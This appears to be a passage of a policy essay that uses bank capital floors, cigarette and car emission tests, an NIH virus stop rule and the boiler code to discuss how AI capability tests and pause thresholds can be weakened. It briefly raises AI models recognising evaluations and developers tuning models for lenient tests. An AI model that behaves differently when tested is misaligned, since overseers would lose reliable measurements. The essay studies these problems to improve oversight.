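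Under the floor, a bank's total must be at least 72.5% of the standard total, so the standard total can be at most about 1.4 times the bank's. If an AI capability doubled every four months, a similar rule would limit the delay from a developer's lenient measurement to just under two months. But such a rule protects people only if the standard test is demanding. A floor set at 72.5% of GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC Prize's Standard harness would be 45%, so OpenAI could have reported less than half of the model's score on the other harness without breaking the rule.

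### The floor in 2026

The floor was due to start in January 2022. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, the committee postponed it by a year and kept a five-year phase-in, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. By October 2025, nearly all the committee's members had put the floor into their rules, as Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) reports, but putting it fully into effect is taking much longer.

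In the European Union, the floor began at 50% in 2025 and rose to 55% in 2026. Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework* gives 2032 as the date for full application. Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and plans to apply them from January 2027, two years later than it first intended, according to Eurofi.

The United States may take a different approach. EY's *US Basel III Proposal* (2026) describes how its banking regulators withdrew their 2023 proposal on 19 March 2026 and issued a new one. They took comments until 18 June. The new version has no output floor for banks' trading businesses, and Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reports that this strengthened calls for Europe to loosen its rules too. The Brussels think tank CEPS replies in *Do Not Blame Basel* (2026) that the American plan is a poor precedent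 because it would remove most of the advanced modelling approaches. An output floor limits how much banks can gain from using their own models, so it matters less if they can hardly use those models.

The European Commission reopened the question anyway in a 2026 consultation on the competitiveness of EU banks, and the industry asked for a weaker floor. European banks have more to gain from one than American banks do. *Revised Basel output floor to bind 41% of European banks* reports an early Basel Committee estimate that the floor would determine the capital requirements of 41% of the European banks sampled but only 6% of those in the Americas. The argument about foreign competitors resembles the one behind clauses that let AI developers relax their safeguards when a rival has weaker ones.

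### Do the standard formulas measure risk worse?

Banks also argue, with some justification, that the floor replaces a good measurement with a bad one. Very few German companies have a credit rating, so the basic standard formula gives almost all of them a weight of 100%. At a bank held by the full floor, each extra €100 of unsecured lending to such a company would require €5.80 of capital, however risky the borrower was. The bank would again have a reason to choose the riskier borrower, which was the original complaint about Basel I. The European Union has softened this by temporarily allowing a lower weight for unrated companies that the bank's own model classifies as safe, which brings the bank's estimates back into the calculation.

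But a model can rank borrowers well and still understate their risk, as the approved German models did. A bank needs a good ranking to set interest rates, but its capital has to cover actual losses. CEPS also notes that the floor does not prohibit internal models, so banks can still use them to choose borrowers and price loans.

Regulators could instead keep each bank's ranking of its borrowers and raise its risk estimates to match the defaults that followed. German banks have enough corporate defaults each year to make this possible. An AI regulator could not correct a developer's estimates of catastrophic risk this way without waiting for catastrophes to happen.

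## Cigarette and car tests that decided whether legal limits were met

Bank regulators fixed a formula and let banks estimate the risks that went into it. For cigarettes and cars, European law sets a limit in milligrams and prescribes the test that shows whether a product exceeds it. A manufacturer can still get a dirty product under the limit, although this system looks much harder to manipulate. It can help write a test that gives low readings, or design the product to do better in the test than in ordinary use. The third method, cheating, is the only one that is clearly illegal. An example is software that detects the test and cleans up the exhaust only while the test is running.

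### How holes in a filter lower the reading

Under EU law, the smoke of one cigarette may contain at most 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. Manufacturers measure these amounts with a smoking machine, following a method from the standards body ISO. The machine takes a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute, and a glass-fibre filter traps the tar.

Many cigarette filters have tiny ventilation holes. The holder on an ISO machine leaves them open, so each puff draws in air that dilutes the smoke. Smokers block the holes with their lips or fingers, and they take larger and more frequent puffs than the machine does.

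Canada modified the method to get closer to this behaviour. Its "intense" version takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds with the holes fully blocked, the settings that *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco on the Tar, Nicotine* describes for tests of Australian cigarettes. If v is the share of each puff that enters through the holes as air, then

smoke drawn per minute = puff volume × puffs per minute × (1 − v).

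For a cigarette with v = 80%, the ISO machine draws 35 × 1 × 0.2 = 7 millilitres of smoke a minute. The Canadian machine draws 55 × 2 × 1 = 110 millilitres, almost 16 times as much. The holes account for a factor of five and the gentler puffing for a factor of about three. The formula probably exaggerates the difference in total tar, because a cigarette burns down sooner when the machine puffs harder. But it shows how ventilation lets a manufacturer lower the reading by much more than it lowers what a smoker inhales.

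People also smoke more like the Canadian machine than the ISO one. *Characteristic Human Individual Puffing Profiles Can Generate More TNCO than ISO* recorded how Marlboro smokers puffed over 36 hours and replayed those patterns on a smoking machine. The emissions were closer to the Canadian results and could be at least twice the ISO ones. The smokers puffed even more often than the Canadian method assumes.

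European law uses the ISO method to decide whether a cigarette is legal, a more ambitious purpose than the method originally had. When the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a similar method in 1967, it explained that the test was meant to rank brands under identical conditions, much as ARC Prize's Standard harness ranks AI models, and did not measure what any human smoker inhaled. The American version became obsolete in 2008 because it failed to represent how people really smoked, according to *A Comparison between Cigarette Topography from a One-Week Natural Environment Study*. The European Union, however, still uses the ISO version.

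### Who wrote the smoking-machine method

In *Tobacco Control*, Bialous and Yach (2001) traced the method's origins through internal company documents that became public when American tobacco lawsuits were settled. They searched the archives for terms such as "ISO", "tar and nicotine deliveries" and "CORESTA". CORESTA is a research organisation that began in 1955 as a group of industry chemists. Tobacco companies and state tobacco monopolies dominate its membership.

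CORESTA did the research, compared results between laboratories and wrote a recommended method. ISO's tobacco committee then turned it into an international standard, usually with few changes. In a 1993 letter, a Philip Morris employee estimated that the committee was about 80% industry, a much larger share than Corporate Europe Observatory found on the European AI committee. The employee's advice was to "do all the technical work within CORESTA and then have it endorsed by ISO".

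Of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 meeting, only seven said they represented a national standards body. The chair had worked for Imperial Tobacco and was credited with inventing a ventilated filter. When government laboratories wanted to join the experimental work in 1996, CORESTA's minutes recorded a proposal to invite them to help validate methods that CORESTA had already chosen.

The most damaging document is a 1993 Philip Morris memo about an earlier European limit of 15 mg of tar. The company saw the limit coming in 1988 and helped assemble a team from 23 national markets, which spent three years harmonising the test methods. According to the memo, the new method lowered Marlboro's European reading from about 15.5 mg to about 14.5 mg, though "no product change ever took place". This comes close to capture in the narrow sense that Wei and colleagues use, since it links the company's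 action, through an identifiable mechanism, to a limit that no longer required a change to the product.

Baker (2014) disputes this account in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, objecting that Bialous and Yach used "a few highly selective quotations" to allege that the industry had written the method unilaterally and changed it to suit itself. The selection is a weakness, because anyone who searches a large archive for incriminating phrases will find some, and an employee may exaggerate the company's influence to impress a manager. Harmonising the methods also had a legitimate purpose, because different countries were getting different readings for the same cigarette. The Marlboro memo is harder to dismiss, since it gives readings from before and after the change.

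Still, the 1 mg that Philip Morris gained was small compared with the effect of the holes. The industry could keep that larger advantage as long as the committee kept a test method that left the holes open.

### When one tobacco company objected

Tobacco companies sometimes disagreed about the method. In the early 1980s British American Tobacco sold a cigarette called Barclay, which had four air channels along the outside of its filter. The machine measured 1 mg of tar, and the company marketed the cigarette as "ultra-light". The reading was 5 mg when the channels were blocked, and a smoker's lips would inevitably block some of them.

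Philip Morris protested that the standard method did not suit such a filter. British American Tobacco answered that all ventilated cigarettes gave people more than they gave machines, so Barclay should not be singled out. The two companies argued about this at ISO meetings in 1985, 1986 and 1988. In 1989 they agreed that CORESTA would develop a new test for channel-ventilated cigarettes that left the readings of conventional ones unchanged. Philip Morris also agreed to stop its lawsuits over Barclay.

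British American Tobacco had been right that its rivals benefited from the same flaw, but the settlement dealt only with one company's advantage over the others. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could be tempted to accept a similarly limited fix in their planned standards authority.

### What Dutch scientists measured with the holes blocked

In 2018 the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, used the Canadian method to test 100 cigarette brands sold in the Netherlands. Every brand gave at least twice the levels its manufacturer had declared. DutchNews' *Tar, nicotine in cigarettes far exceed official test results* (2018) reported that Marlboro Prime had the largest gap, with 26 times the declared tar and 17 times the declared nicotine.

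RIVM repeated the exercise for *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023), using a similar method from the World Health Organization. It smoked 20 cigarettes of each filter brand on the Dutch market and compared the averages with the ISO results that companies had entered in a European database. Tar was 1.7 to 17 times higher, nicotine 1.2 to 11 times and carbon monoxide 2 to 15 times. Even after RIVM allowed for measurement error, no brand met the limit for tar or carbon monoxide, and only three met the nicotine limit.

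| Brand | Tar declared, ISO method | Tar measured, holes blocked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Prime | 1 mg | 17 mg | 17 |
| Karelia S Crème | 3 mg | 30 mg | 10 |
| Davidoff Gold | 5 mg | 22 mg | 4.4 |
| Marlboro Red | 10 mg | 28 mg | 2.8 |
| Gauloises Brunes | 10 mg | 17 mg | 1.7 |

These results undermine the claim that the ISO method at least ranks cigarettes correctly. Karelia S Crème has less than a third of Marlboro Red's declared tar, but slightly more tar when the holes are blocked. Marlboro Prime and Gauloises Brunes then give the same amount of tar, although the declared figure for one is ten times that for the other.

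The declared figures also suggest that manufacturers design cigarettes with the limit in mind. More than a third of the 74 brands declared exactly 10 mg of tar, the legal maximum. This is not in itself misconduct, because any company that must stay under a limit will aim for it. But with so many brands at the maximum, a change in the test method could push a large part of the market over it at once.

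### The foundation that read the standard

In the summer of 2018, the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation and 14 other organisations asked the Dutch product safety regulator, the NVWA, to take non-compliant filter cigarettes off the market. They argued that the limits should apply to cigarettes as people smoke them. The regulator refused, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court.

The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the use of the ISO method in its first ruling, in February 2022 (*Filter cigarettes*, 2022). The EU's tobacco directive requires the ISO standards and mentions no alternative. An international treaty requires governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests, but the court held that the treaty does not forbid all industry participation. It also held that the "mere fact" that tobacco companies had taken part in writing the standards at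 ISO could not make the law invalid.

The studies that the Dutch court had cited against the method also could not invalidate the directive, because they appeared after the EU adopted it in April 2014. Researchers had been criticising the method for decades by then. Under this reasoning, better measurements cannot invalidate an older law, however large the error they reveal, and only a change in the law or its methods can correct that error.

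Under the ruling, the ISO standards bound manufacturers, who had access to them, but not the general public, because the EU had never published them in its Official Journal. If the standards did not bind the foundation, a national court could still consider whether another method better reflected how people use cigarettes. A Rotterdam court did so in November 2022 and gave the regulator six weeks to start ensuring that cigarettes met the limits, according to DutchNews' *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022).

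Tobacco companies, the regulator, the health ministry and the foundation all appealed. In April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the foundation could not rely on any other method because it had been able to read the ISO standards, according to the court's summary, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), which gives the foundation's side, says that the foundation had consulted the standards for the case. The Dutch appeal court then annulled the Rotterdam order, and Blik op Nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten* reports that this decision is final.

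The foundation did win something for others, because the EU court held that people must have free access to standards that a health law relies on and that the EU must bear the cost. This matters beyond tobacco because a harmonised standard for AI would also be a private text with legal effects. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the ruling and stressed that it left their copyright protection untouched. Free access would let outsiders see how a test works, but the ruling prevents them from using a better test to show that a product breaks the law.

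The judges ruled this way because a limit means something only together with its test method, and companies could not plan if every court chose its own. Courthouse News' *Cigarette showdown at EU court ends with a twist* sums up their reasoning by saying that the system works only if everyone uses the same method. Legislators had also set the 10 mg limit with the ISO machine in mind. With the filter holes blocked, the same limit would have banned every filter brand RIVM tested, which legislators had never openly decided to do.

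### What regulators have done since

In 2018 ISO published a stricter "intense" smoking method, with the same puffs as Canada's and the ventilation holes fully blocked. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* used it alongside the older ISO method. ISO has therefore partly corrected its work, but the tobacco directive still refers to the older method.

RIVM wants the World Health Organization's method written into the law. According to TabakNee, the Dutch health ministry and the regulator agree in principle that the current method is inadequate, and the foundation hopes the planned revision of the directive will replace that method. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026) notes that the European Commission already has the power to adapt the measurement methods to scientific progress. Members of the international tobacco treaty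 could also agree on a common method.

Whoever changes the test will also have to choose a new limit. A limit of 30 mg with the holes blocked would let almost every current brand stay on sale, while keeping 10 mg would remove them all. An AI regulator that switched to a more demanding model test would face the same choice, and developers would have a good argument for raising the threshold to match.

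### From the laboratory to the road

European regulators used to test cars only in laboratories, on rollers and at a fixed pattern of speeds. *From Laboratory to Road*, a series by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official carbon dioxide figures with the fuel that drivers used. The gap grew from less than 10% for cars sold in 2001 to around 40% by the mid-2010s. At a 40% gap, a car with an official figure of 100 grams per kilometre would have emitted about 140 on the road.

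The laboratory procedure stayed largely the same over those years and drivers probably didn't change their habits much, so most of the growth must have come from carmakers. They could choose favourable test conditions and tune their engines for the test's gentle accelerations. Like putting holes in a cigarette filter, this may break no rule, and it can work better each year as engineers get to know the test.

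Volkswagen went further by fitting some of its diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. American regulators revealed this in September 2015. On the road, the cars emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

The Dutch foundation also calls filter cigarettes "rigged", but the comparison with Volkswagen is not quite fair. Anyone can see the holes in a filter, and the ISO procedure requires them to be left open, whereas Volkswagen hid its software from regulators. It makes no difference to the person breathing the smoke or exhaust whether a company cheated or merely designed its product for the test, but the legal difference is large. A regulator that discovers cheating can punish it under the existing rules, but it has to write a new test to stop companies from designing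 for the old one.

Road testing addresses both problems, because software cannot easily distinguish the test from ordinary driving and there is no fixed pattern of speeds for engineers to tune the engine to. A similar test for AI would have to resemble ordinary use closely enough that the developer could not tune the model for it and the model could not recognise it.

### A limit of 80 that allowed 168

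The EU adopted such a test after the scandal. Since 2007 its law had limited nitrogen oxides from diesel cars under the Euro 6 standard to 80 mg per kilometre. The new procedure measured emissions on the road with portable instruments. It did not apply the limit of 80 directly, but multiplied it by a "conformity factor", as DieselNet's *EU court rejects “excessively high” RDE NOx limits* (2018) explains:

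road limit = laboratory limit × conformity factor.

The Commission's 2016 regulation set the factor at 2.1 for a transitional period and 1.5 after that. The legal limit stayed at 80 mg per kilometre, but a new diesel car could emit 80 × 2.1 = 168 mg per kilometre on the road, and later 80 × 1.5 = 120 mg.

Carmakers had asked for leniency. The trade publication Global Fleet's *EU court says 110% NOx leniency for RDE test is illegal* reports that they "succeeded in convincing the Commission" to raise the figure from 80 to 168. BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* likewise reports that the Commission gave manufacturers extra time after industry lobbying. These brief press summaries agree with each other, but they are much weaker evidence than the tobacco companies' own letters. The European Parliament could have stopped the change, but according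 to Greens/EFA's *Ruling stops license to pollute* (2018), the group's objection there in 2016 fell short of the majority it needed.

The Commission defended the factor as a correction for statistical and technical uncertainty. Portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones, so a car that emits 80 mg might read higher. If readings can be 50% too high, this could justify the later limit of 120 mg. The transitional limit allowed a further 48 mg, which gave manufacturers time to clean up their engines. Measurement error cannot explain that extra allowance, because the same instruments would be used before and after the limit changed.

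### Who gets the benefit of an imprecise instrument

Even an honest estimate of measurement error does not determine where to set the limit. Suppose a reading can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction. The reading for a car that emits 80 mg could then be anywhere from 53 to 120 mg. The table shows how cars would fare under four possible road limits with this error.

| Highest reading that passes | Dirtiest car that could pass | Cars that could fail |
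|---|---|---|
| 168 mg | 252 mg | Those above 112 mg |
| 120 mg | 180 mg | Those above 80 mg |
| 80 mg | 120 mg | Those above 53 mg |
| 53 mg | 80 mg | Those above 36 mg |

A limit of 120 passes every car that obeys the law, but it can also pass cars that emit more than twice the legal amount. Lowering the limit to 53 would fail every car that breaks the law, and could also fail some that emit less than half the legal amount. The test is equally imprecise at either limit, and the regulator's choice between them determines whether its errors harm manufacturers or the public. Averaging four repeated tests would halve the typical error if errors are random and independent, but it would not correct an instrument that always reads low.

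The Dutch tobacco regulator also gave manufacturers the benefit of the doubt. Its own research, using the official ISO method, found that four in ten cigarettes broke the limits, some with almost 30% too much tar. According to DutchNews' *Four in 10 cigarettes break rules on tar and nicotine* (2019), the regulator told reporters that it allowed a margin of 20% for tar and nicotine and 25% for carbon monoxide. That would explain why it left most small excesses alone, but an excess of almost 30% is outside the margin.

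Raman and colleagues want the margin for pause thresholds applied the opposite way, so that uncertainty leads to an earlier halt. A developer could argue, as carmakers did, that because its tests are imprecise, only a result well above the threshold should count. When an estimate is as uncertain as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice between these two rules could matter more than the threshold itself.

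### Three cities without standing

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the Commission's figures in court. They had restricted traffic to reduce air pollution and feared they could not keep out cars that had passed the new test.

In December 2018 the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, ruled for the cities (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*, 2018). It held that the Commission could set test procedures, but that only the legislature could change the limit of 80, because the limit was an essential part of the law. By multiplying the limit, the Commission had in effect amended it. The judges added that even if technical constraints could justify some adjustment, a difference this large made it impossible to tell from the test whether a car met the Euro 6 standard.

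The court annulled only the limits and kept the rest of the road test. It left the annulled limits in force for up to a year after any appeals, so that cars would still have limits while the EU wrote new ones.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and in January 2022 the Court of Justice set the judgment aside on grounds unrelated to emissions (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). It held that the regulation did not concern the cities directly enough for them to challenge it, because EU law stopped member states from blocking the sale and registration of approved cars but still let cities restrict traffic.

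The appeal did not settle whether the Commission had been allowed to double the limit. A member state could have challenged the regulation without proving that it was directly concerned, but the two that appealed supported the Commission. The people who breathed the exhaust had even weaker grounds to sue than their cities. Brokers' customers are in a similar position at FINRA. A law on pause thresholds could avoid this problem by stating who may challenge a test method and including people who would be harmed if the method were too lenient.

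The Commission lowered the factor anyway, cutting the planned 1.5 to 1.43 before it took effect in 2020, which made the road limit about 114 mg. For new models approved from September 2023, it reduced the factor again to 1.1, or 88 mg. Portable instruments may have improved over that time, and engineers certainly learned more about their errors. But if a margin of 10% is enough now, the original 50% was probably more lenient than measurement error justified.

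## A stop rule for virus research written by the researchers it bound

Tobacco companies and carmakers had years to shape the tests for their products, but in 2016 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one of its grantees took less than six weeks to agree on a stop rule for virus experiments. The grantee proposed the one-sentence rule, which said that work would stop if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain. Five years later, the NIH and the grantee disagreed about whether a virus had exceeded that limit.

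### The pause of 2014 and the policy that replaced it

On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which make a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading. The pause covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals via the respiratory route. It did not cover tests of naturally occurring viruses unless the tests seemed likely to have that effect. NIH initially stopped 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, replaced the pause with a review policy known as the P3CO framework. Under this policy, a panel from across the department weighs the risks and benefits of research that could produce an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, but only if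 the funding agency refers the project to it.

Both rules depended on a forecast, and the researchers seeking the funding were best placed to make it. NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, told its staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when they were unsure, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023).

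### Forty days of letters

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied animal diseases, had held an NIH grant for research on bat coronaviruses since 2014. It paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China to do some of the work. In May 2016, NIAID staff read EcoHealth's yearly progress report and suspected that the pause covered its plans to build chimeric viruses, which combine parts of different coronaviruses. In a letter dated 28 May, which became public in 2022, NIAID asked EcoHealth to decide for itself within 15 days whether the pause applied, and withheld the next year's funding until EcoHealth answered.

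EcoHealth replied on 8 June that the new viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous. According to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024), it also proposed that if a virus grew better than its parent by a set amount, or grew more efficiently in human airway cells, EcoHealth would immediately stop all experiments with that virus, tell NIAID and help decide what to do next. Kerr (2021) gives the set amount as one log, a factor of ten.

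On 7 July NIAID agreed that the pause did not apply. Its letter referred to EcoHealth's promise to stop, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet. The promise therefore probably helped EcoHealth get its money, which gave it a reason to propose a limit it didn't expect to reach. Such a rule can still be useful, because it restricts the research only if that forecast is wrong. But this rule had to work without much other scrutiny. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the research, describes the committee's vetting as informal and reliant on assumptions.

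NIAID changed the rule several times over the next three years.

| Document | What triggers the rule | What EcoHealth must do |
|---|---|---|
| EcoHealth's offer, June 2016 | Growth above a set amount, or better growth in human airway cells | Stop immediately, tell NIAID, help decide what follows |
| Award terms, November 2016 | Growth more than 1 log above the "parental backbone strain" | Stop all experiments with these viruses and send the data |
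| Award terms for year 4, May 2017 | No rule, which HHS calls an accidental omission | – |
| Award terms for year 5, June 2018 | Growth more than 1 log above "wild type strains" | Notify NIAID immediately; HHS may review further work |
| Renewal, July 2019 | No rule, because NIAID thought the new work did not need one | – |

The grantee, EcoHealth, wrote the strictest version of the rule. NIAID left out the test in human airway cells, lost the rule for a year, and then replaced the duty to stop with a duty to notify. These changes do not fit Wei and colleagues' narrow definition of capture, because nothing in these documents shows that EcoHealth asked for the weaker wording. Carelessness and the 2017 change in federal policy explain the changes at least as well as capture does. In June 2020, NIAID included a duty to stop immediately in a new EcoHealth award.

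The missing airway test might have mattered. NIH (2021) told Congress in an October 2021 letter that the research had not needed departmental review because the bat viruses "had not been shown to infect humans". Kerr points to a March 2016 study, co-written by a collaborator of EcoHealth's president, in which one of the parent strains grew well in human airway cultures. Both statements can be true, because growth in cultured cells does not show that a virus infects people. But EcoHealth had offered to treat better growth in such cells as a reason to stop, and NIAID's terms did not require this.

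### Three ways to measure "growth"

NIH found the disputed result in EcoHealth's fifth-year grant report, which arrived in August 2021. Mice infected with a chimeric virus had become sicker than mice infected with the parent strain. NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had "failed to report this finding right away", as its grant required. However, the rule was about viral growth, and NIH's letter gave no figure for it. HHS later pointed to a graph in the report that "possibly" showed an increase of more than one log.

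EcoHealth disputed this in its reply to the inspector general. It said that virologists normally measure growth by viral titre, the concentration of virus that can still infect cells. The graph showed genome copies per gram of tissue, which include the remains of dead and incomplete viruses. The chimeric virus was ahead only at the start of the experiment, and by the end there was no clear difference. The laboratory had also used few mice and never repeated the experiment, so the early lead might have been chance.

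The rule amounts to a simple comparison:

log₁₀(amount of new virus ÷ amount of parent virus) > 1.

It doesn't specify what to count or when. The invented figures below show how much that can matter in a single experiment.

| What the laboratory counts | New virus | Parent | Ratio | Log₁₀ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome copies, early | 50 million | 1 million | 50 | 1.7 | Over the limit |
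| Genome copies, at the end | 120 million | 100 million | 1.2 | 0.1 | Under the limit |
| Infectious virus, early | 500,000 | 100,000 | 5 | 0.7 | Under the limit |

The last row assumes that 1% of the new virus's genome copies came from infectious virus, compared with 10% of the parent's. If the share were the same for both, the ratio would still be 50. EcoHealth's objection therefore changes the result only if dead virus inflated one count much more than the other. Nobody can check this, because the laboratory did not measure titres in the experiments EcoHealth reported for either year.

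This also weakens EcoHealth's position. If "growth" meant titre, the laboratory never measured the quantity that was supposed to stop its work, so the rule could not have been triggered whatever the virus did. EcoHealth had proposed the rule and was responsible for making it work. When HHS suspended EcoHealth in 2024, it cited a failure to monitor virus growth adequately (quoted in Ernst, 2024).

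NIH has the stronger argument about timing, at least under the 2016 wording. To trigger that version of the rule, a virus had to "show evidence of" enhanced growth, and an early lead is evidence. Under the 2018 version, an experiment had to "result in a virus with enhanced growth", which leaves more room to argue that a temporary lead doesn't count. Neither version set a minimum number of animals or repetitions for a result.

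The comparison strain changed as well. The 2016 wording allowed only one comparison, because a chimeric virus has one backbone. "Wild type strains" could also include the virus that supplied the other part. If a new virus grew 20 times as well as one parent virus and five times as well as the other, it would be unclear whether it had passed the limit.

Even the rule's critics had trouble stating it. The House Oversight Committee (2021) first described it as growth "1,000 percent that of the original virus", which is tenfold. It then described a virus 1,000 percent more virulent, which is elevenfold and refers to how sick the virus makes its host rather than how much it grows. The *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022), sent to NIH's acting director, called it peculiar that EcoHealth had not specified in its proposal how it would evaluate pathogenicity.

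### Had EcoHealth already reported it?

EcoHealth said that the graph came from an experiment it had already described in its fourth-year report, which it emailed to NIH in April 2018. NIH told the inspector general's auditors that it could not determine whether the two reports described the same experiment. By 2024, HHS was saying that NIH's experts considered it more likely than not that the experiments were different.

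The laboratory notebooks could have settled this. NIH asked EcoHealth for them in November 2021 and again in January 2022. EcoHealth passed the requests on to the Wuhan institute, which never supplied the records. EcoHealth had little leverage by then, because NIH had ordered it, 18 months before the first request, to stop paying the institute. Politics had also made it difficult for American and Chinese scientists to communicate.

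The date of the experiment also affects which award terms applied. If EcoHealth is right, the experiment took place in the year when the terms accidentally omitted the rule. If NIH's experts are right, it took place under the 2018 terms, which required EcoHealth to notify NIAID but not to stop. HHS treats the rule as having applied without a break from 2016 to May 2019, and EcoHealth certainly remembered its own promise, but neither year's award terms required it to stop. EcoHealth's account would also embarrass NIH, because it would mean that NIH staff had the result for over three years without commenting on it.

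EcoHealth argued that reporting the result in a yearly progress report was enough, because the award terms did not use the phrase "immediately notify" and set no deadline. The point about wording is weak, because the 2018 terms told EcoHealth to notify two named officials "immediately". EcoHealth was right that the terms set no deadline. The HHS Office of Inspector General agreed with NIH that a yearly report is not immediate notification, but found no evidence that NIH had explained how or how quickly EcoHealth should notify it. NIH promised to publish a definition within 90 days of the audit.

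The fifth-year report was also almost two years late. It was due at the end of September 2019, and EcoHealth submitted it on 3 August 2021. EcoHealth said that NIH's online system had locked it out once the grant was renewed. The auditors found a draft from July 2019 but no sign that EcoHealth had reported being locked out. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2024) quotes testimony that someone at EcoHealth had blocked one login method by entering a wrong password about three times, then logged in by another method the same day.

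NIH should have asked about the missing report within 30 days, but it didn't ask until July 2021. Lauer (2021), the official in charge of NIH's outside grants, explained then that the report had been due even while the renewal was pending. When a stop rule depends on the grantee's own reports, someone has to check that they arrive.

### Who was supposed to decide

Nobody outside the dispute ruled on whether the virus had passed the limit. The Wuhan institute made the measurements, EcoHealth interpreted them, and NIH formed its own view years later from a graph. The inspector general's auditors declined to judge the science because they considered it beyond their expertise. In the bank loans that Behn and colleagues studied, defaults eventually showed whose estimates were wrong, but no later event could show who was right about the virus.

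NIH and HHS still imposed penalties. In August 2022 NIH ended the Wuhan institute's part in the grant because it had not received the records. It also required EcoHealth to have its partners' laboratories inspected every six months. HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding on 15 May 2024 and suspended its president, Peter Daszak, six days later (HHS 2024). In January 2025 it barred both from federal funding for five years. The penalties were heavy for a small organisation, but they came too late to stop an experiment that had ended by 2019.

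A few more clauses would have prevented most of the argument. The rule could have required the laboratory to measure infectious virus at set times, compare it with the backbone strain under the same conditions, and treat a tenfold lead at any of those times as the trigger. It could have given EcoHealth 24 hours to email a named official and send the raw data. Virologists at either EcoHealth or NIH could easily have written these clauses. The 2016 terms also should have said what would allow the work to restart, but they did not. OpenAI's proposal for perplexity limits at least names a milestone, though a vague one.

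### American policy in 2026

The federal rules have changed twice since the audit, at least on paper. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy that was to replace the 2017 framework a year later. Researchers would have first assessed whether their own project was covered, and their institution and the funding agency would then have checked that assessment.

On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The order covers work that could have serious consequences for society and would "seek or achieve" certain outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. The word "achieve" improves on the 2014 definition by covering results nobody anticipated. But the order contains no numerical limit and no method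 for measuring an increase.

The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write the replacement. The office missed that deadline, and researchers seem to have entered 2026 with a pause in force and no finished policy on what would end it.

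## The boiler code as an industry-written standard that regulators adopted

EcoHealth's stop rule failed partly because nobody had specified the measurement. American engineers had more success with steam boilers. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a code for building them, which people in the boiler trade helped write. Most states later made it law, and catastrophic failures became rare. The code is the main precedent in which industry authorship doesn't seem to have ruined the standard.

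### Explosions before the code

In 1880, 170 steam boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* took these figures from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* counts 159 explosions that year. *Steam*, a handbook from the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, reports 198 explosions for 1887 and a similar yearly average over ten years, and adds that many more probably went unrecorded. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so roughly one in 500 exploded each year.

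Boiler explosions were hard to miss. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for insurers from about 1916, describes boilers that flew half a mile or more. In 1894, 36 boilers exploded at once at Shamokin, Pennsylvania. On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts (The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion*, 1905). The explosion and the fire that followed killed 58 people and injured 117.

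Massachusetts responded by setting up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. Ohio and several cities copied them.

### Who wrote the code

The boiler makers' trade association, founded in 1889, adopted standard materials and then spent much of the 1890s lobbying states for uniform inspection laws (Maritime History of the Great Lakes). Companies that sold boilers in several states had reason to prefer one set of rules, and strict rules would also stop cheaper competitors from saving money on thin plate. But some boiler makers and railroad managers opposed ASME's code.

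ASME formed its committee in 1911. E. D. Meier, president of the Heine Boiler Company and an active member of the trade association, was one of the people behind the effort. Its chair, John A. Stevens, was a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board (ASME). The industry's text therefore probably drew heavily on a public one, whereas the committee that standardised cigarette testing took its methods from the tobacco companies' research organisation.

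The code had no legal force until states adopted it. State officials formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce it consistently, with the aim of "one code, one inspector, and one stamp" (National Board). A manufacturer could then sell boilers built to one design in any participating state.

### How much of the improvement came from the code?

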